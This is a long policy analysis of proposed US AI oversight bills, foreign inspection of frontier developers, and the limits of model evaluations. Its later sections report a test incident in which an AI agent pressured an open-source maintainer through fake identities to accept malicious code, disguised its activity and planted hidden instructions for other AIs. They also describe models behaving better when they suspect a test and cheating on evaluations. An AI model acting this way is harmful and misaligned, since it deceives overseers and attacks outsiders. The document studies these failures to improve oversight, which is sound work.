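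Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. Politico published it on 16 October, and a spokesperson said it reflected the framework the company had been promoting since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

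*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government would have to prove all this to a court and that the evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. There is no statute now, but a law that states when the government may block a model can also rule out blocking it for any other reason, and officials would then lose some of their informal influence. Similarly, the July FRONTIER bill's emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

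Whether this is a defect depends partly on how much one trusts the officials. Requiring a court hearing first protects a company from an administration that uses safety as a pretext, which is a real concern when the criteria are secret. But it also delays any action until a judge is persuaded. FRONTIER's approach seems better, because the secretary can act first and the company can challenge the order immediately.

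| Proposal | Who tests, and with what access | When | Who may block a model, and on what finding | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the company | Before internal use and before release | Commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026. Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
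| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | Commerce Department regulator, by withholding approval | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Licensed verification organisations, with unredacted records, for the largest developers | Continuously | Commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced 23 July 2026, since revised. Main rules due in 180 days |
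| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Federal programme, with code, training data and weights | Before deployment | Automatic ban if the developer does not cooperate | 2025 Senate bill, not law |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Before release, up to a deadline | Nobody; CAISI only recommends safeguards | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Periodically | Government, if it proves an imminent risk of large-scale harm to a court | Leaked October 2026; company revising it |

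### Ten days before release

The proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Northgate will release Osprey in ten days. A tester finds that Osprey breaks into a replica of a power company's control network in three of twenty attempts, and concludes that a moderately skilled criminal could use it to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Northgate replies that the replica lacked defences that real networks have, and that freely available models do nearly as well. Both positions are reasonable, and settling the question would take about a month.

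Under MONITOR, Northgate cannot release Osprey without approval. The regulator does not have to prove that Osprey is dangerous, and can withhold approval while the tester repeats the experiment with better defences. If Osprey turns out to be harmless, the uncertainty will have delayed Northgate's release by a month.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, Northgate can release Osprey unless somebody stops it. The verification organisation must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it decides that the risk is imminent, but has no such duty if it thinks the evidence is merely worrying. Suppose it refers the case, and the secretary issues a provisional order a week before the release date. The secretary can do this on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving Northgate notice and a chance to fix the problem.

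That order would last 45 days and expire 38 days after the planned release, leaving time for the extra month of testing. To delay Osprey further, the secretary would have to make a written finding to support a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding. Northgate could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington.

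Northgate would have a good argument there, because FRONTIER counts a model's help in building a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". The company's point about free models could therefore decide the case. The word "imminent" is also a problem, since nobody knows of a criminal who is waiting to use Osprey. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticises recent emergency proposals in general for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it.

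Under **Anthropic's draft**, the tester must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing the assessment. If the assessment takes another two weeks, the deadline falls after Osprey's release. A conscientious tester might well report the risk sooner. The government would then have about a week to persuade a court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Northgate's experts would testify that it was neither, and Osprey would probably be released on time.

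**SAFE** would make this situation less likely, because government evaluators would have tested Osprey before Northgate's staff began using it in March. If the problem still appeared at the last minute, the secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which is easier to show than that the danger is imminent. But neither the testing nor the power to block would help a company's neighbours in the law's first 18 months, when the secretary could do little more than issue emergency orders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes these orders as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Disputed evidence might not meet that test either.

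MONITOR handles this case best if Osprey is dangerous and worst if it is safe. FRONTIER is a reasonable compromise if a month of work can settle the dispute. It is much less suited to a longer dispute, because the secretary has to keep finding that a catastrophe is imminent while the experts still disagree.

### The chances of a law

Congress has been slow to vote on any of this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, negotiators were discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar seemed far from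 a deal (2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

All of the bills now have little time left. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, including the one Schiff introduced a month earlier. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but the bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Of the three leading bills, only SAFE has support from both parties, and it has a single Republican sponsor.

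Even if Congress passed a bill quickly, it would take a long time to affect developers. If SAFE became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028. Under the July version of FRONTIER, officials would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verification organisations, which would then have to hire people who can test a frontier model. Until then, federal oversight would depend largely on what developers agree to and what the White House can persuade them to accept.

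## Can a country inspect developers based abroad?

A government can force entry to a company's offices only on its own territory. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, a right of entry in British or European law would cover few of the offices, staff and computers that matter. But these governments control their own markets, so they can ban a foreign developer from selling its models there unless it hands over documents, submits to tests or lets inspectors in.

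Inspectors abroad, unlike those at home, therefore need the developer's consent. The host state (the country where the developer sells) can only make refusal expensive, which may be enough if its market is large. Suppose Northgate is based in California and earns a profit of $1 billion a year in the European Union. If an EU inspection costs it $100 million in staff time and delay, it will probably accept. It would rather leave a country where it earns $30 million a year than accept the same inspection there. It might also refuse the EU inspection if its home state, the United States, objected and could withhold $2 billion in government contracts.

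### The White House and the British testers

Britain has not had even this kind of leverage, because UK AISI's testing is voluntary. The arrangement worked well for almost three years. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's evaluations found dozens of vulnerabilities and that ten other countries set up similar bodies.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and added, "Because they're American companies."

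Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations, and it said it was working with the government to widen access. The company declined to comment on the request. It had little choice in any case, because the government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

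British ministers negotiated with the developers and American officials over the next few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister told Parliament that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not mention Mythos 5.1 (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

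Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It may have lasted longer. The American official described a US review before sharing as "our policy with every new frontier model", so the White House had probably made the request some time before Politico heard of it.

Testing that depends on a company's goodwill therefore also depends on the goodwill of its government. Anthropic's chief executive had called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", so the company was hardly hostile to oversight. It still withheld the model after a request, and no legal order has been reported. The reversal restored the earlier position, in which American developers may share their models with Britain but have no duty to.

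It is less clear that a British law would have helped. Suppose Parliament had given UK AISI the right to test any model on sale in Britain. Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there, so it could have withheld the model without breaking the law. If it had been selling the model, it would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and it would probably have obeyed the one that could block its exports. The negotiations succeeded without a law, although one might have strengthened Britain's position, because American officials would have known that keeping a model from UK AISI also meant keeping it from British customers.

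### The British clause

On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the British government tabled an AI clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill mainly aims to protect essential services, such as health, energy and drinking water, from cyberattacks. It had been in development for more than five years, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The clause arrived at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial amendments, and Smith complains that this left members almost no time to examine it.

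The Bill covers businesses that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a law firm's briefing. Smith expects the clause to cover AI developers as "critical suppliers". If an energy company or data centre used a model, both the model and its developer could fall within the law. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems and require it to run its own tests. Ministers could impose sanctions if it refused.

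The government describes a narrower purpose for the amendment, which is to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Both accounts could be right, since ministers often take a broad power for a narrow purpose.

The link to essential services would probably exclude few frontier developers, because the same general-purpose model can write advertisements for one customer and write control software for another. Having one power company as a customer could be enough to bring Northgate within the law. The link would do more to limit what inspectors could examine. They would have good grounds to test Osprey's hacking skills, weaker grounds to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and still weaker grounds to examine a model that Northgate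 used only inside its own offices in California.

Open-weight models are particularly difficult because a British energy company can download a Chinese model and run it without the developer knowing. On Smith's reading, the developer could then become a critical supplier to a company it has never dealt with. A fine would have little effect on a developer with no staff, property or revenue in Britain, so the government would do better to order the energy company to stop using the model.

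Much of the Bill's practical effect comes from duties on organisations that the government can reach. Regulated organisations would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to report significant security breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. The government could therefore learn of an attack by a foreign company's AI agents from the victim, even if the developer had not noticed it. The public learned of the Hugging Face intrusion in roughly this way.

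The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. After the Bill passes, ministers plan to consult the industry and write secondary legislation, the detailed rules that an Act allows them to make. Parliament will then have another chance to look at the AI powers, although it can normally only accept or reject such rules.

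### Compelled access and the power to stop

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in its 18 November report *Guardrails for growth*, lists access to models and the power to halt them as separate gaps in British law. Developers currently decide which risks society should accept, but the committee argues that the government must ultimately make that decision because it is accountable to Parliament.

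The October clause would be a step towards compelled access, at least for models that essential services use, but Smith's account of it does not include a power to halt a release. A separate amendment to the same Bill would go further. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would open the way to "last-resort" powers for the Secretary of State and require reports on AI emergencies to consider systems that could escape human oversight.

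A British stop order would have a limited effect on a foreign developer. A minister could stop British hospitals from using Osprey, but could not stop Northgate from training it in California or selling it in Canada. The committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap, and notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights.

The committee does not expect one law to solve this. It recommends combining targeted rules for known risks with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and international cooperation. Unlike a release test, this duty could apply to harm in Britain even if the developer had not put the model on sale there, but Britain would still have to enforce it against a company abroad.

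### The European Union's powers

The EU has gone further than Britain, and its powers are already law. Its AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Foreign developers must normally appoint a representative inside the EU for officials to deal with. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER bill.

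Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to postpone separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. The proposal did not change the August 2026 enforcement date.

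Suppose Northgate has released Osprey in the EU, and the Commission doubts what the company has said about its hacking test. The Act gives the Commission four main powers:

- **Documents (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the records that the Act requires Northgate to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the company has complied. Northgate risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading, for example because it leaves out the first March score.
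- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, the Commission's AI Office can test Osprey itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test the model to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the interface that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including the source code.
- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask Northgate to meet its duties under the Act or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
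- **Fines (Article 101).** Northgate can face a fine if it refuses any of these requests. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Northgate could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

These powers include most of what an inspection body would need, but none of the four articles gives officials a right to enter a developer's premises. Officials could obtain both of Osprey's scores and repeat the test, but they would not meet the engineer who could explain why a manager had ordered the second one.

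The Act is also unclear about internal deployment. Its duties apply to models on the EU market. The preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that used a model only in California could reasonably argue that the Commission had no authority over that model. The models behind the Hugging Face intrusion were of this kind, since OpenAI did not intend to release them.

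OpenAI reported the episode on the German wiki to the Commission, so at least one American developer already formally answers to a European regulator. Handing over source code would be a much bigger step, particularly if the White House asked a company not to. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether they would be effective in such a dispute.

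### Whose sovereignty?

The United States has a reasonable objection to foreign inspection. A frontier model may be able to find unrepaired flaws in American networks, and a foreign tester with early access could learn of them first. The danger also grows with the number of testers. If 30 countries each held a copy of a model's weights, and each copy had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26%.

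But a tester does not always need the weights. UK AISI could run many tests remotely while the model stayed on the developer's own computers. The security objection to handing over weights is therefore strong, but it is much weaker when applied to supervised remote testing. The case for waiting until the Americans have finished their own review falls somewhere in between. A short delay to repair known flaws is easy to defend, but an indefinite one would leave every other country dependent on the American review.

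That dependence is the main problem for the host state. Its people can be harmed by a foreign model but have no vote in the country that regulates the developer. An American reviewer will naturally look first at risks to American systems, and the White House official gave that as the aim. The United States has also kept its testing framework secret, so other governments cannot easily judge whether the review covers the risks that worry them.

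However, a country that insists on inspecting a foreign developer may lose access to its model. Some developers already release models later in Britain and the EU than in the United States, or withhold them altogether. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own, and that its cyber defenders need the best models to find and repair software flaws as quickly as attackers can exploit them. Losing access could therefore leave Britain worse off, even if it had the right to demand an inspection.

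Basing the right to inspect on market access raises a harder problem. If Britain may demand a model's source code as a condition of selling there, so may China or any other country with a large enough market, whether its inspectors are trustworthy or hostile. The developer's home state will want to decide for itself which inspectors to trust, and it can use export controls to enforce that decision. So in practice, foreign inspection will probably depend on alliances as well as market size.

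### The comparison with drug plants and aircraft

Supporters of foreign inspection can reply that countries already accept it in other industries. The FDA inspects foreign plants that make medicines for American patients, and the United States can keep out products from a plant that refuses. An American government that does this can hardly object in principle to foreign inspection of American companies. This is a good answer to the general objection about sovereignty, because a plant's owner can turn the inspectors away and sell its medicines elsewhere, so the home state keeps control of its territory.

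Aircraft regulation is a closer comparison in one respect, because few countries build large airliners and most have to rely on another country's regulator. Under international agreements, a country usually accepts much of the work of the manufacturer's home regulator and checks selected points itself, but it keeps the right to act alone. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, the EU's regulator on 12 March, and the United States, where Boeing is based, on 13 March. The EU's regulator later carried out its own review and test flights, and cleared the aircraft about two months after the US regulator did.

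The case shows that host states can stop the use of a foreign product before its home regulator does. Control of their own airspace was enough to ground the aircraft, and they didn't need a right to enter Boeing's factories. The European review did need Boeing's cooperation, but Boeing had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted European airlines to fly its aircraft again.

Germany cannot use market access to pressure a developer that has never sold anything in Europe, yet that developer's AI agent can break into a computer in Germany while running in California. Aviation regulators don't face this problem, because an airliner that never flies to Europe cannot crash there. Restricting market access also works badly for products that can cross a border unseen. Customs officers can stop a shipment of medicine, but they cannot stop somebody from downloading a model's weights.

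The comparison also assumes the home state sees the product as an ordinary commercial one. Foreign regulators test American airliners, but they don't expect the United States to let them test its newest fighter aircraft. When the US government limits a model like Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, it treats the model more like a fighter than an airliner.

Market access is therefore a sound basis for inspecting models that a developer wants to sell in the host country, but a poor one for inspecting models it keeps to itself, which may include the most capable ones. The host country needs the home country's help to inspect those, which is one reason the committee is taking evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

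## What would inspectors examine, and what could they miss?

Once inspectors have access to a frontier developer, they can usually establish whether the company followed its own policy, guarded its model and told the truth about its tests. They will find it much harder to establish what the model might do later, when other people use it. Tests of AI models are only a few years old, and although a single bad result can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, no number of good results can prove that it isn't.

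### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose inspectors arrive at Northgate in April, a few weeks after Osprey's two hacking tests, with the right to enter, test and ask questions. They first decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also warn against examining one part of a company as if it were the whole. Inspectors who looked only at Osprey could miss an older model running on the same open network. But a full examination might not finish before the June release, so the inspectors choose to examine Osprey's hacking skills and the network's security, and reserve the right to widen the inquiry.

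Next they obtain access, which means accounts, documents, a copy of the model to query and enough time to use them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks. UK AISI and another tester, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer visit would let inspectors design their own tests, fix the ones that break and rerun those that give odd results, though it would also take up more of Northgate's staff time.

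The inspectors then test Osprey on exercises that Northgate has never seen. They also repeat both March tests to learn which score better reflects the model.

They compare the results with Northgate's records, and the records with what Northgate has told the government. Even an honest company may not know what its records contain. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which its Claude models had got into real systems. The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering files for METR, and they contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So an outsider's request for files exposed a gap in the company's own search. (Claude did the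 closer reading of the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. An inspector might prefer to repeat that with another developer's model.)

Inspectors interview staff after reading the records, because they then know what to ask. They ask Northgate's engineers who ordered the narrower test, whether anyone objected, and what happens when an alarm goes off at night. Confidentiality agreements can keep staff from answering outsiders. Anthropic let its staff share confidential information with METR for an initial eight weeks. An inspector's legal powers could override such agreements without the company's permission.

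Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft report but not influence its conclusions. The board, and sometimes the regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter version. The report should state the conditions under which each finding holds, for example that it applies to one version of Osprey on a sealed network. The finding would no longer hold if Northgate changed the version or the network.

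Finally, the inspectors return to check that Northgate has sealed the network. For the longer term, Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance.

### What each level of access can establish

What inspectors can conclude about a model depends heavily on how much of it they can see.

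| Inspectors can use | They can establish | They still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Whether ordinary users can get dangerous help from it | What it can do once somebody gets round its filters |
| Queries to a version without its model safeguards | More of its underlying ability, and how far the product's safety depends on filters | Whether it failed a task through inability or for some other reason |
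| Internal workings and weights | Whether extra training brings out hidden abilities, and what happens inside the model as it answers | How the company trained it and uses it |
| Training records and computing logs | What went into the model, what the company's own tests found, and whether there are signs of undeclared training | Anything that nobody recorded, or that somebody falsified |

Charnock and colleagues call the first two rows "black-box" access, because the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs. Some evaluators also get the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal from a real failure. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. "White-box" access is complete and includes fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that can show how the model would behave if somebody altered it.

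They think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and would use grey-box access for a model significantly more capable than the last. White-box access, with comprehensive information about the model, suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result. A body that can issue stop orders would often face such cases. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks only for "appropriate" access, so a developer and an inspector could easily disagree about what it requires.

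Inspectors could also use computing logs to check whether the company has models it has not mentioned. Suppose Northgate has 100,000 chips, and the jobs it has declared account for 80% of their time over 90 days. The other 20% equals 20,000 chips running for the whole period. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could have done about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in the FRONTIER bill. Northgate may have an innocent explanation, such as broken chips or hundreds of small experiments, but the inspectors would know to ask about the undeclared time. They would also have to trust the logs, because they have few tools comparable to the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use to detect tampering.

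Wide access doesn't guarantee a reliable conclusion, because the company may have chosen or altered what it shows. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. They might confirm that Osprey passed the second March test. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company, so they would have a good chance of finding the first test too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that most frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones aim for AAL-2 soon. A right of entry would help a government inspector reach AAL-2, but ruling out forged logs would require AAL-4, which nobody can yet deliver.

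### What government tests have found

UK AISI has published many more test results than CAISI. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 sorts hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. The institute also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long series of steps. In the spring of 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attacks. It also found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

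In July UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, withholding a dangerous closed model gives defenders roughly half a year before something similar is free to download. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, the same month and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

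The institute also tests whether users can get round a model's filters. The business magazine Raconteur reported that the institute had made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, all of which were vulnerable, and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is only about three for every hundred attempts, but an attacker can keep trying until one works.

Government testers can also find a problem before release without having the power to act on it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that the institute ran before the model came out. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. In simulated hacking exercises, with its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 3 September, and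 the public could not read the institute's findings until 28 September. Only OpenAI could decide whether to delay the release, though the result did not prove that it should have, because the released model has filters meant to block such attacks.

### The Mythos 5 test

UK AISI designed the GPT-6 Astra test as a pure simulation because an earlier test had gone wrong. In late July 2026, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network.

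According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

UK AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people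 harmful files and left hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But the activity began on 25 July, and the institute did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute then stopped every run within an hour. It published its account on 4 August. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had by then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

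The test itself was part of the cause. In some runs UK AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. The institute also pointed out that the public cannot use these models in this configuration. However, iTnews notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the classifiers built into its general product, so the test was closer to real use than it might seem.

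The institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. Nobody would have learned this from the company's summary of a test score. But a public body had exposed strangers to an attack to learn it, and an observant maintainer did more to prevent harm than any of the institute's controls. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

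### What the follow-up found

During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then sought to find out whether the model would have stopped if it had seen stronger evidence that the maintainer was real.

Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue from there, with a simulator in place of the internet. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run.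 When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25.

What a model says it would do may not match what it does, which matters for inspectors because asking is a natural way to check a model. Mythos 5 gave the right answer and then behaved differently. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question.

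Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. So UK AISI could have discovered this behaviour without involving real people, but it might not have thought to look for it if the July test had not gone wrong.

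The low figures are hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The high figures may overstate how often a model would attack real targets. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the targets were real.

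### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a model passes all 300 of the inspectors' tests. If the tests are independent and the model fails each one with probability p, the chance of 300 passes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

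A 1% failure rate would be far too high for many purposes. A popular model might carry out 100 million tasks a day, and at that rate it would fail at a million of them. To rule out a rate above one in a million, inspectors would need about three million trials without a failure. At $10 a trial, that would cost $30 million, and Northgate might change the model before they finished.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 30 times, and the model always does the same thing in the same scenario. The inspectors then have only ten results, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. UK AISI's July runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

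The same reasoning applies to visits. If each visit independently has a 30% chance of finding a violation, four visits have a 76% chance of finding it (1 − 0.7⁴), which is a good argument for modest but repeated inspections.

Suppose half of all violations are in places that inspectors check, where each visit has a 60% chance of finding each one, and half are on a server that they never see. A single visit finds 30% of violations on average, four visits find 49%, and even a hundred visits would not find more than half. Repeat visits can also miss the same violations because the same team makes the same mistake each time, or because a company learns from one inspection what to tidy up before the next. Inspectors can reduce this problem by changing teams and methods and arriving unannounced.

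### What tests miss

All these calculations apply only to situations like those the inspectors tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a successful test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, and that success on one set of tasks may not carry over to others. A regulator most wants to know the upper bound, which depends on the resources the tester allows. UK AISI found in 2026 that standard tests limit how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes the measured ability. A well-funded criminal could therefore get more out of Osprey than the inspectors did.

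Scores can also mislead because a model may pass by exploiting a flaw in the exercise. UK AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Tests of whether a model will misbehave are even less mature. In November 2025, UK AISI called them "still nascent" and thought the scientific problem was significantly harder than measuring what a model can do.

Danger also depends on who uses a model and for what. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software can help the company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. Inspectors can measure how often Osprey breaks into a replica network. But to predict how many attacks its release would cause, they would also need to know who will get access, what else those people could use, and how fast defenders will fix their systems, which no laboratory test can determine.

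The most worrying limit is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in the company's own tests, cautioning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

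The best reply is that much of an inspection does not depend on the model's behaviour. Inspectors can check whether Northgate's network is sealed even if Osprey recognises a test. They can also check who is able to copy the weights, whether an engineer can stop a run at three in the morning, and what the staff did about the last alarm. In OpenAI's case, they could have asked why the tests continued after the alert on 27 June.

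This is a strong reply, but it assumes that inspectors know what good conduct looks like. UK AISI's July test followed common practice, with internet access on and classifiers off, so an inspector who compared it with other testers' work would probably have passed it. A better standard would be whether the company could contain a model that tried to cause harm. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly says that test environments should prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Inspectors could apply that standard to a company's internal deployment without predicting what the model will do. This would be harder after release, when the company no longer controls everything the model can reach.

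### Keeping the secrets that inspectors see

Inspectors who can examine a model closely may also be able to leak it. A thief who obtained Osprey's weights could run it without Northgate's filters. Less complete access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a real cyberattack. A list of ways round the model's filters would be valuable to criminals. Inspectors who visit several developers may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

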